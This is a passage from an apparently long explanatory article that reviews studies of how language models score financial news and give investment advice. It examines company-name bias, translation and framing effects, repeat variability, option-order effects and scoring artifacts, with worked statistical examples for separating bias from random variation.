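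Their main measure is the variance of each news item's scores across companies, averaged over all the items. The table gives selected results. The square root of the variance shows roughly how far scores differed from their average, in points on the scale. The last row is for a hypothetical model that picks whole numbers from −10 to +10 at random.

| Model | Variance across companies | Square root |
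|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.598 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.211 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 1.909 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.277 | 2.3 |
| FinQwen | 9.363 | 3.1 |
| Xuanyuan-70B | 10.837 | 3.3 |
| Xuanyuan-13B | 19.180 | 4.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 28.106 | 5.3 |
| Random scores | 36.667 | 6.1 |

The scores from Baichuan2-7B, a small open model, had about three-quarters of the variance that random scores would have. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is mainly useful for understanding the method.

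Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on financial text can make a model less rational. Their best example is FinQwen, which had nearly eight times the variance of Qwen-14B, the general model they compare it with. But DISC-FinLLM, another finance-trained model, had a variance of 6.1, about the same as the general model Baichuan-13B at 6.0. They also report that larger models in the same family tend to vary less. Baichuan2's variance fell from 28.1 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 6.2 with 13 billion. The Qwen models don't follow this pattern, with variances of 0.79, 1.21 and 0.78 at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters.

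### Whether the psychologists' labels fit

Zhou and colleagues interpret the variance across companies as an anchoring effect. In psychology, anchoring means that people's estimates stay too close to a number they saw earlier, even if it is irrelevant. A researcher could test a model for this by mentioning an old share price and checking whether the model's valuation moved towards it. The name swap contains no such number, so the effect it can detect is closer to the influence of reputation.

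They measure overconfidence by the standard deviation of the same scores, which is just the square root of the variance they use to measure anchoring. The only difference is that for overconfidence they compare finance-trained models with general ones. Overconfidence normally means being more certain than one's record justifies, and establishing that requires knowing how often the model is right.

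The label "representativeness" fits even less well. People show this bias when they judge how likely something is by how typical it looks and neglect how common it is. Zhou and colleagues checked whether scores varied with a company's size or industry. A model that considers a company's industry may be using the background information that people with this bias ignore.

For every model, the correlation between score and company size was below 0.10. Size could still have mattered, because its effects on good and bad news could cancel out. If a model gave a small firm +6 for a new contract and −6 for a fine, and gave a large firm +3 and −3, the larger size would halve every score, but the correlation over both items would be zero. Industry had a clearer effect in some models. FinQwen consistently gave lower scores to steel companies and banks. ChatGLM2-6B and Qwen-7B had opposite leanings between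 industries, so at most one of those two patterns can be right.

To test framing, Zhou and colleagues asked models a separate set of 200 multiple-choice questions about risk, first in Chinese and then in English. Each question had a cautious, a neutral and a bold answer. The share of questions that a model answered differently in the two languages ranged from 23.5% for GPT-4 to 65.0% for Qwen-14B. Answers chosen at random would differ about 67% of the time.

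Translating a question is a better-justified test than swapping the company's name, because a faithful translation keeps the question the same. But translation is not framing in the usual sense, and a model's answers may differ because it is worse at one of the languages.

The totals show whether a model's answers mostly changed in one direction. GLM-4's answers differed between the two languages on 28% of questions, but its cautious answers only rose from 88 in Chinese to 92 in English, so most of the changes cancelled out. Qwen-14B's cautious answers rose from 52 to 112, which is more worrying for a bank that serves clients in both languages.

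The translation may also be at fault. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, had GPT-4.1 translate 144 financial claims from English and asked native speakers to review the results. Their review led to new human translations of 5 claims in Chinese, 12 in Greek and 31 in Bengali. Without it, more than a fifth of the Bengali comparisons would have used a poor translation.

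### Four attempts at a repair

Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the variance on five models, all by changing the prompt.

1. Step-by-step reasoning: the model writes a short analysis before giving its score.
2. Filtering: the model screens out irrelevant context, then scores what remains.
3. Name replacement: the researchers substitute something else for the company's name.
4. Causal knowledge: the researchers add four relevant statements from a collection of 200,000 about causes and effects in finance, drawn mostly from analysts' reports. One example is that remote work during the epidemic helped software service companies.

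| Method | GLM-4 | ChatGLM3-Turbo | MiniCPM-2B | Xuanyuan2-6B | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.598 | 1.067 | 1.409 | 13.999 | 28.106 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5.382 | 5.671 | 7.039 | 6.668 | 12.660 |
| Filtering | 3.230 | 4.406 | 8.380 | 9.756 | 25.958 |
| Name replacement | 0.710 | 1.012 | 1.385 | 1.236 | 12.688 |
| Causal knowledge | 0.769 | 2.200 | 1.195 | 10.111 | 8.763 |

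Step-by-step reasoning more than halved the variance of Baichuan2-7B but made GLM-4's nine times as large. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes weak models more logical, while longer replies give steady models more chances to drift. But some of GLM-4's extra variance could be good judgement, because reasoning lets the model consider what the news means for a particular company. The variances alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

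Causal knowledge gave the best result for Baichuan2-7B. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues reported a 68% reduction for their most biased model. The same method doubled the variance of ChatGLM3-Turbo.

Name replacement looks like the best overall fix, and it cut Xuanyuan2-6B's variance by 91%. However, it removes the company's name, whose effect is being tested. A model that never sees the name cannot treat the company unfairly because of it, but it also cannot use anything it knows about the company. An investor who asks what a lawsuit means for a particular bank would get an answer that isn't specific to that bank.

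Replacing the company names did not remove all the variance in scores. If every company received the same substitute, prompts about the same item should have differed only in details such as the industry. Yet Baichuan2-7B's scores still had a variance of 12.688, so close to half of its original variance may have had nothing to do with names. GLM-4's variance was slightly higher without the names than with them. Its original variance of 0.598 could therefore be entirely repeat disagreement, the variation that appears when a researcher sends the same prompt again.

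Like the share-price model that always predicts "increase", a model that answered 0 to every item would look good, because its variance would be 0, lower than that of any model in the study. A researcher could catch this by reporting the gap between a model's average scores for the nine good items and the nine bad ones. A repair that shrinks this gap along with the variance makes the model less useful.

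### A bank and a steel firm

The argument against the models is that they scored the same news differently when the company's name changed. If an item describes a fine worth 2% of annual revenue, a critic can reasonably ask why the fine should be worse for one company than for another.

There are often good reasons to read the same news differently for different companies. When a bank buys back its shares, it uses up some of the capital that protects it against losses, but a large bank can usually afford this. A small steel firm that does the same may be spending cash it will need when steel prices fall, or its managers may be signalling that they think the shares are cheap. A large bank is used to lawsuits, while a similar case could occupy a small firm's managers for years. Converting amounts into proportions doesn't remove these differences. The same problem arose when Yang and colleagues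 put the name of the largest company in a sector into another firm's earnings call.

A model that ignores such differences can look better than one that accounts for them. Suppose a buyback deserves a score of 2 for the bank and 6 for the steel firm. A model that gives those scores has a variance of 4, twice that of GPT-4, while a model that gives both companies a 4 has a variance of 0 but is wrong by two points each time.

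The score for company c can be split into four parts:

s_c = m + k_c + b_c + e_c

Here m is the model's average score for the news, k_c is an adjustment that relevant facts about the company justify, b_c is bias for or against the company, and e_c is random variation. If the last three are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

Var(s) = Var(k) + Var(b) + Var(e)

Zhou and colleagues measured the total on the left and treated all of it as irrational. Their follow-up work gives some reason to think that knowledge explains little of the variation in the worst models. They grouped the written analyses of one news item by topic and extracted the main words. GLM-4's included "termination", "transaction restructuring" and "withdrawal", while Baichuan2-7B's included "change", "decision" and "information". An analyst who knew the company would probably use more specific words than Baichuan2-7B's.

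The researchers also estimated how much each word of the prompt affected the answer, by approximating how far the answer's probability would fall without that word. Company and industry names had more influence in Baichuan2-7B than in MiniCPM-2B, one of the steadier models. This supports the view that the names caused some of the variation, but we would expect names to influence a model that uses knowledge about the companies and industries as well as one that is biased.

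### Adding the name to a real report

A test can avoid creating false news by keeping each report with the company that issued it. In *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024) took descriptions of business performance from Japanese earnings reports published between 2019 and 2023. They asked seven models to rate each text from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company named in the prompt and once without. They measured company-specific bias by subtracting the score without the name from the score with it.

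| Model | Texts with two valid scores | Name raised the score | Name lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,249 | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10,241 | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,240 | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10,249 | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9,950 | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10,192 | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,876 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The name changed between 12% and 33% of scores for the first six models, nearly always by one point. Qwen2-7B gave two usable scores for fewer than a fifth of the texts, so the low figures that make it seem the least biased describe only those texts.

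GPT-4o raised its score far more often than it lowered it, and Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite. These general shifts may not be about particular companies, because the two prompts also differ in wording. A researcher could subtract a model's average shift from each company's own shift to see which companies it favours. Some texts may also identify the company even when the prompt does not. For example, the paper's sample passage, from Nissan's accounts, mentions the Nissan Group. If a model recognised the company in both versions, the comparison would understate the effect of knowing its name.

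The favoured companies differed between models, even between two from the same developer. GPT-3.5's score rose more often for smaller companies and for those whose shares had recently done badly. The paper describes the size result as a bias against smaller companies, but its table shows the opposite. GPT-4o favoured larger companies and those whose shares had recently done well.

Nakagawa and colleagues also followed share prices for 60 trading days after each report and calculated the abnormal return, which is the return beyond what general market movements would predict. If seeing a company's name led a model to use relevant knowledge, companies whose scores rose when the name was shown might later outperform companies whose scores fell. For GPT-3.5 they did, by 1.40 percentage points after 60 days. But this was the only one of 28 comparisons, covering seven models and four periods, that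 was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Returns are also a weak test of a model's knowledge, because investors know which company issued a report, and the share price may already reflect anything the model added.

A persistent bias could affect market prices even if it contains no information. In an economic model that Nakagawa and colleagues adapted from earlier work on irrational traders, a share μ of investors follows a biased language model and expects too high a price. If the bias has a long-run average of β and the interest rate is r, it adds μβ/r to the price, before an adjustment for risk. A temporary departure of size d from that average adds μd/(1 + r). With a tenth of investors following the model, an interest rate of 5% and a bias of 0.01 on a price of 1, the lasting bias adds about 2% to the price and the temporary one about 0.1%. Random scatter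 in the language model's scores should therefore distort prices much less than a steady preference for the same companies.

### Sentences that settle the answer

Another design makes knowledge about the company irrelevant. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences whose content determines the correct label, whoever the subject is. In one, financial disclosures revealed undisclosed business ties, which should count as a conflict of interest for any name. In the formula above, this is meant to make the justified adjustment zero.

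The researchers tested 16 open models with the names of politicians, countries and 1,200 companies from ten industries, using about 1,000 sentences for each task. The company tasks covered sentiment, financial risk, breaches of regulations, and product or service quality. For each sentence, they took the difference between a name's score and the average for all names, and divided it by the standard deviation. They then averaged the results over all sentences.

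This average measures how consistent the bias is. If a name helped in some sentences and hurt in others at random, its average over 1,000 sentences would usually lie within about 0.06 of zero. The average over all the company tasks was +0.82 for Google, +0.69 for Microsoft and −0.59 for the Venezuelan oil company PDVSA. The averages don't show how large the changes were, because dividing by the standard deviation puts a model that barely reacts to names on the same scale as one that reacts strongly.

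Western companies scored higher on average (+0.045) than companies from the Global South (−0.023). The direction of the bias could also depend on the task. Financial companies scored +0.103 on product or service quality but −0.139 on regulatory breaches, so a single figure for a model's bias towards them would hide the difference.

Comparing languages is another check on the claim that the names matter. The models' leanings were more than twice as strong in English as in Russian or Chinese, but mostly ran in the same direction. Russia and China each scored less favorably in their own language than in English. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models learned these associations mainly from English text.

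This is better evidence of bias than the variance across Chinese companies, although it covers single sentences rather than full reports. It also depends on whether the sentences alone determine the answer. A sentence can state that a company broke a rule, but financial risk is a matter of degree, and the same missed payment may be more dangerous for a company with heavy debts. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that some differences may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

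### Leanings when the evidence is balanced

Investors usually have to weigh evidence on both sides. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested how language models do this, using 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent reasons to buy and reasons to sell each share, each predicting a price change of exactly 5%. Six other models then read equal numbers of reasons on each side and had to answer "buy" or "sell". Each model decided ten times per company, with the reasons in a different order each time.

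The score for each company is the difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" decisions, divided by ten. A model that always gives the same answer for a company scores 1. The lowest possible score is 0, but a model that chose at random would average about 0.25, because ten random choices usually don't split evenly.

| Model | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter | Highest sector score | Lowest sector score |
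|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 | Energy, 0.96 | Consumer defensive, 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | Technology, 0.84 | Basic materials, 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 | Utilities, 0.65 | Consumer cyclical, 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 | Energy, 0.54 | Basic materials, 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Energy, 0.48 | Communication services, 0.34 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.45 | 0.38 | Basic materials, 0.47 | Communication services, 0.32 |

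Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies. The scores don't establish this, because they are absolute values and don't show whether a model leaned toward buying or selling. DeepSeek-V3 had firmer leanings on large companies, but its scores would be the same if it had firmly recommended selling them. A model that answered "buy" every time would score 1 in every sector without using the company's name.

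The sector differences are also uncertain. After seeing the results, the researchers compared each model's highest-scoring sector with its lowest. Eleven sectors make 55 pairs, so some sizeable gaps would appear by chance. Llama 4 Scout's gap was significant at the 0.1% level and is probably real. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was significant only at the 3.5% level, which is much weaker evidence.

Their test of investment style does show which way a model leans. It set momentum arguments, which hold that a rising share will keep rising, against contrarian arguments that it will fall back. Each view supported buying and selling equally often, so a general preference for "buy" could not produce a lean. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, by margins from 3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 68 for Qwen3-235B. The significance tests are puzzling, since Mistral-24B's margin of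 31 points counts as insignificant while DeepSeek-V3's margin of 25 points counts as highly significant.

Leaning towards buying or selling when the evidence is balanced is not irrational in itself. The models could not choose to hold the share, so they had to break the tie somehow, and using knowledge about the company is reasonable. For some companies, the invented reasons may also have been more convincing on one side.

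The better evidence of bias comes from trials in which the researchers strengthened the opposing side. Models nearly always switched when they read only evidence against their preference, but they switched much less often when even a minority of the evidence supported it. In the test of investment style, models read equal numbers of supporting and opposing reasons, but the supporting reasons predicted a 5% move and the opposing reasons a 15% move the other way. Most models still switched in fewer than 60% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest style preference, switched the most. An investor may trust background knowledge over a news report, but it is hard to see why a general preference for contrarian arguments should outweigh a predicted loss three times as large as the gain.

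### Changing the reader instead of the company

The truth of a claim about a company doesn't depend on who reads it, and Liu and colleagues used this fact to build a test with correct answers. They took 144 financial claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 121 false and 23 true, and asked 22 models to judge each claim with and without a description of the reader. The descriptions varied the reader's job, habits of mind, region, ethnicity and religion. One described a small investor who had followed friends into a profitable investment and now saw them buying shares in another company.

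Liu and colleagues measured bias as the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1. For true claims, F1 combines the share of true claims that a model recognises with the share of its "true" verdicts that are correct. In English, the 22 models averaged 0.489 on true claims without a description. The story about the friends lowered this average by 0.184. Five models fell to zero because they recognised none of the 23 true claims. Scores for false claims changed much less.

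Newer and larger models mostly did better. GPT-5 mini's F1 fell by 0.070 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 0.029. The F1 of DeepSeek's reasoning model rose by 0.133, which the formula counts as bias because it ignores the direction of the change. The formula can also miss inconsistency. If a model changes its verdict on one true claim from "true" to "false" and on another from "false" to "true", its F1 stays the same. Counting changed verdicts would measure inconsistency more directly.

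The effects of other descriptions varied. The models tended to do worse on true claims when scenarios were set in mainland China and the wider Asia-Pacific region, and better when they were set in America. For some ethnic and religious groups, the effect reversed when the reader was a company owner instead of a small investor.

These verdicts should not have changed, but the cause may be the prompt's wording rather than prejudice. The prompt includes the words "You are a retail investor", which a model may treat as an instruction to answer as such a person would. Describing the reader in the third person and asking whether the claim is actually true would remove much of the doubt about the cause.

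It is less clear whether changing the source of a claim should change a model's answer. In an example from *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a model recommended buying a share when the source was JP Morgan's top analyst, but only holding it when the source was a small investor's blog. Both versions gave the same revenue, growth and price-to-earnings ratio. If those figures were certain and complete, the source should not matter. In practice, a reader might trust the bank's figures more, or infer something from the analyst's decision to recommend the share, which is a form of information leakage.

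### Separating knowledge from bias

Invented companies would help separate the influences on a model's score, because the model has no history to recall for an invented name and the researcher can state the company's size and sector in the prompt. Four comparisons would then isolate different influences.

| Comparison | Likely source of a difference in scores |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, sent twice | Random variation |
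| Two invented names with the same stated size and sector | The sound of the names, plus random variation |
| One invented name with two different stated sectors | What the model believes about the sectors |
| A real name and an invented one with the same stated size and sector | What the model has learned about the real company |

Suppose a researcher asks a model to score a buyback many times, always stating the same company size and sector. The scores have a variance of 1.0 when the prompt is repeated unchanged, 1.2 across invented names and 6.0 across real names. The sound of the names then adds about 0.2 to the variance, and associations with real companies add about 4.8. The researcher has to choose the invented names carefully, because a name that contains "Bank" or sounds Japanese would bring in associations of its own.

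The 4.8 gap between the real companies could still reflect what the model knows about them, because two steel firms of the same size may have very different debts. The researcher could also add those facts to the prompt and see whether the gap shrinks. If a gap remains once the prompt states every relevant fact, it is hard to defend, although critics may disagree about whether the list is complete.

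Researchers can check a model's scores against actual price reactions, which don't depend on their own judgement. Suppose share prices have typically risen by 3% more than expected after buybacks by small steel firms, and by 0.5% more than expected after buybacks by large banks. If a model scores the same buyback 6 for a small steel firm and 2 for a large bank, its scores are in the right order. Reversed scores would need another justification, and equal scores would miss a real difference.

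This comparison works only for groups of companies. In a name swap, most of the companies never made the announcement, so they have no price reaction to measure, and the researcher has to use the average for similar firms. That average can justify a difference between banks and steel firms but not a preference for one bank over another. Individual price movements are also noisy, and investors may have expected the news. The buybacks should postdate the model's training data, because otherwise its answers may reflect share price movements in that data.

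## Whether the disagreement exceeds chance variation

A language model can give different answers to two equivalent questions even if neither the wording nor the company's name affects it. A researcher can tell how much of the disagreement between two versions of a question comes from the change of wording only by also measuring repeat disagreement, which means sending the same prompt again. The order of the answer options and mistakes in reading the replies can also make a model look inconsistent.

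### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If uᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Suppose the only possible replies are "buy" and "sell", and "buy" has probability 0.7 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to about 0.84. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the most likely token, so the reply should be "buy" every time.

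Replies can vary even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0. Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are almost tied, but one changed token can alter everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering. Providers also update their models without notice, as Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) point out in *Randomness In Large Language Models*.

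### How 42% of pairs can disagree for no reason

Suppose a model says "buy" with probability 0.7 under both wordings of a question and otherwise says "sell". Two replies disagree if the first is "buy" and the second is "sell", or the reverse, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If a model says "buy" with probability 0.7 under either wording, the wording has no effect. A researcher who sends each wording once would still find that, on average, 42% of pairs disagree. Sending the first wording twice would give the same rate. For a model that says "buy" with probability 0.95, the rate would be 9.5%.

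The remedy is to subtract repeat disagreement from disagreement across wordings. Let p be the probability of "buy" under the first wording and q under the second. Replies to different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Repeat disagreement is 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

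The excess disagreement, (p − q)², is zero when the wording has no effect, but squaring makes real effects look small. If the second wording lowers the probability of "buy" from p = 0.7 to q = 0.5, answers disagree 50% of the time across wordings and an average of 46% of the time when the same wording is repeated. The excess is only 4 percentage points, although the share of clients told to buy has fallen by 20 points. A researcher should therefore also report the direction and size of the change, p − q. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged, however. If a wording raises the probability by 20 points in half the scenarios and lowers it by 20 in the rest, the average change is zero, but the excess disagreement is still 4 points.

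A test with ten repeats could work as follows.

1. Send each wording ten times in separate conversations, alternating between the two so that an unannounced update affects both.
2. Compare every pair of replies to the same wording. Ten replies make 45 pairs.
3. Compare each reply to the first wording with each reply to the second, which makes 100 pairs.
4. Subtract the average rate of disagreement in step 2 from the rate in step 3, and record how the share of "buy" changed.
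5. Average both results over many scenarios.

A single scenario is not enough to show whether disagreement exceeds chance variation. If ten replies split 7 to 3 under the first wording and another ten split 5 to 5 under the second, 50% of the reply pairs that cross wordings disagree. Among pairs that share a wording, 47% disagree under the first and 56% under the second. The estimated excess over the average of those two rates is about −1 point, even if the true probabilities of the first answer are 0.7 and 0.5. Zhang, Cui and colleagues' benchmark of gain and loss wording includes a control with repeated replies.

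Running the test at temperature 0 removes most of the randomness, but it hides how much the wording shifts the model's probabilities. A change in wording that lowers the probability of "buy" from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer the same.

### Splitting up a score

For ratings, a researcher can extend the earlier formula for a news score to cover several events and repeated prompts. Let s be the score that a model gives to event i at company j on repeat r:

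s = μ + Eᵢ + Cⱼ + (EC)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼᵣ

μ is the overall average, and E is the effect of the event, such as a buyback or a fine. C is a lean towards or against a company that recurs across events. The interaction EC is the effect specific to one combination of event and company, such as unusually harsh scores for fined banks. ε is the random variation between repeats of the same question.

If the parts are unrelated, the variance across companies for the same event is Var(C) + Var(EC) + Var(ε). Suppose this total is 3.0 and repeating the same prompt gives scores with a variance of 1.2. The companies then account for the other 1.8. If the steady leans have a variance of 0.3, the remaining 1.5 comes from the interaction. With only one score for each combination of event and company, a researcher cannot separate the interaction from repeat error, so the variances that Zhou and colleagues reported across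 company names are hard to interpret. Both C and EC still mix bias with justified differences between companies.

Repeating the same questions does not replace testing a varied set of scenarios. Suppose a researcher tests 20 scenarios and asks both wordings of each one 100 times, and about half of the 4,000 replies are "buy". Treating the replies as independent would put the standard error of the wording effect (the typical size of its chance error) at about 1.6 percentage points. But if the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 4.7 points, and even unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about 4.5.

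Resampling by scenario accounts for the chance involved in which scenarios were chosen. The researcher draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each scenario drawn. They then recalculate the effect, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate range for the effect. In a test of news scores, the companies are also a sample, so the researcher should resample both events and companies.

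### Option order and misread replies

Some apparent inconsistency comes from the layout of the answer options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between options A and B, which were the same portfolio. They scored each model from 0, where one label gets all the probability, to 1, where both labels get equal probability. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the portfolios are identical, but the same preference for one label could decide a close choice between different portfolios.

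Asking each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, separates the model's preference from the effect of position. Suppose being listed as option A adds 2 to an option's score, and the model's preference for a safe fund over a risky one adds 0.5. When the safe fund is option A, it leads by 2.5 and the model chooses it 92% of the time. After the swap, the risky fund leads by 1.5 and the model chooses it 82% of the time. Half the difference between the two leads, (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, is the model's preference for the safe fund, which stayed the same even though its usual choice changed.

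The program that reads the replies can also make mistakes. If a model always gives the same advice but the program misreads 5% of replies at random, it will record a disagreement in 9.5% of pairs. Repeating the same wording reveals this kind of error, but it doesn't help if one wording produces more replies such as "I wouldn't rule out buying" and the program misreads those more often. People should therefore check a sample of replies without knowing which wording produced them.

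Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, investigated how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of general questions with known answers, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format. They compared two kinds of scoring. Rigid methods look for an answer in a fixed format or compare the model's probabilities for the options. The alternative used a second language model to judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

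On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics questions, scores from a carefully written program that recognised equivalent expressions were about as stable as the judge's.

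Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts may be more an artifact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, but individual answers can change while the average stays the same. When people checked 50 questions from each set, 73% had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The other 27% changed at least once, even though the models ran at temperature 0. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Olivera and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge has its own variance and hidden biases.

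### Repeatability in practice

Older chat models varied so much that a single wrong answer was poor evidence of a human-like bias. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve reasoning tasks, most of them classic tests of human bias, and repeated each task ten times. The same model sometimes reasoned correctly and sometimes illogically about the same task. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 21.7% of its replies but gave other wrong answers in about 44%. GPT-4 made the human mistake in only 4.2%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treated the inconsistency as another kind of irrationality, but they had left the models' settings unchanged, so some random variation was to be expected.

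Simple financial tasks can be much more repeatable. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran five kinds of finance and accounting task 50 times on three OpenAI models. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judged whether a sentence was about the future, they gave the same answer in all 50 runs for over 92% of sentences. Earnings forecasts varied much more, especially from the less advanced models.

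The result also depends on what counts as a difference. At temperature 0, Khatchadourian and Franco found that two small models always gave identical replies on their financial tasks, while only 12.5% of replies from the larger GPT-OSS-120B were identical. Each figure comes from 16 runs per condition, and two replies counted as different if a single character changed, so the 12.5% figure is weak evidence of how often the model's advice would change.

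A model's average score can also stay stable while many of its individual answers change. In *QuantEval* (2026), a test of quantitative finance, average scores on knowledge and reasoning questions varied by less than half a percentage point across three runs. But if a model had a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, its average would typically vary by about 1.4 points between runs, while 42% of its results would change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

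Changing the prompt usually adds to the variation between runs. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) found that none of the three models it tested gave identical answers across repeated runs with the same prompt, and that changing the prompt reduced agreement further for all three.

More recent models still vary between runs. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) had models analyse simulated share returns and decide whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, and 15% and 20% for two versions of GPT-6.1.

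Liu also added one sentence about earlier research to the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed it could beat the average in 32% of cases when the sentence was discouraging and 61% when it was encouraging. For the two GPT models, the figures rose from 19% to 59% and from 34% to 87%. Random variation cannot plausibly explain such large shifts in the same direction. However, the shifts are not necessarily irrational, because a report of earlier findings is evidence, so the two prompts were not equivalent.

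### Reading the probabilities directly

A researcher who can see the probabilities from which a model draws its answer doesn't need to estimate them from repeated replies. In the earlier example, the probability of "buy" would be 0.7 under both wordings, so comparing probabilities would eliminate the 42% disagreement.

Buchanan and Foster did this for seven open models. They described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, ended the prompt with "I choose Option", and recorded the scores for A and B. They then fitted a formula for each portfolio's value:

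V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means greater risk aversion. All twelve models, including the five commercial ones, had a positive β, but the largest value was nearly four times the smallest.

Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while another has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. A model prefers the riskier portfolio if its β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. The fitted values are 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B, so Qwen3-8B prefers the riskier portfolio and Ministral-3-8B prefers the safer one. The formula implies that Qwen3-8B would choose the riskier portfolio about 67% of the time, so two of its sampled replies would disagree about 44% of the time even though its underlying preference is fixed.

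After Buchanan and Foster corrected for option order, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. This should not have affected the choice between the first two, but it changed the relative odds of choosing each one in every model, sometimes by a lot.

This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which the interfaces for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study did not provide. Buchanan and Foster instead sent each question 20 to 50 times and estimated the probabilities from the answers. With 20 replies, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too large for detecting a small wording effect in one scenario.

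The method also applies only to answers that a model gives immediately. If a model reasons first, the probability of its final word depends on the reasoning it has just written, which can vary between replies. A researcher would have to sample many complete replies to estimate the overall probability of "buy". Even for immediate answers, the probabilities of A and B can mislead if the model would normally start its reply with another word. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than A and B. Hua and colleagues also found that comparing the probabilities of fixed options was one of the rigid methods that exaggerated sensitivity to prompts.

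### When a client asks only once

A client who asks once receives one reply, which may be wrong even if the model's advice is sound on average. If buying is worth $80 more than selling and 30% of the model's replies are "sell", clients who follow its advice lose an average of $24 each. Two clients in the same position can also receive opposite advice. Khatchadourian and Franco argue that a bank using a model for credit decisions must be able to show regulators that identical customers get identical results.

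When a model's advice varies randomly between runs, people can also choose the answer they want. If a model returns "buy" with probability 0.7 and "sell" otherwise, an adviser who wants "sell" has a 66% chance of getting it at least once in three attempts. Wang and Wang call selectively reporting favourable runs "G-hacking", but consider the risk low for most of the tasks they tested.

Random variation and bias need different remedies. Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs made results much more consistent. If the model in the 42% example gave the majority verdict of five replies, disagreement would fall to about 27%. But majority voting can make a wording effect larger. If one wording produces "buy" 55% of the time and the other 45%, the gap between them is 10 percentage points with single replies and almost 19 with the majority of five.

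## Whether gain and loss wording pushes advice in one direction

Random variation moves a model's advice in both directions, so chance is a poor explanation when a change of wording moves it mostly one way. In experiments published in 2026, replacing gain wording with loss wording produced large one-way shifts, but the direction depended on the decision. Loss wording made models more cautious when a user asked about a single risky step, such as an investment, but made them gamble more when they had to choose between a certain result and a gamble.

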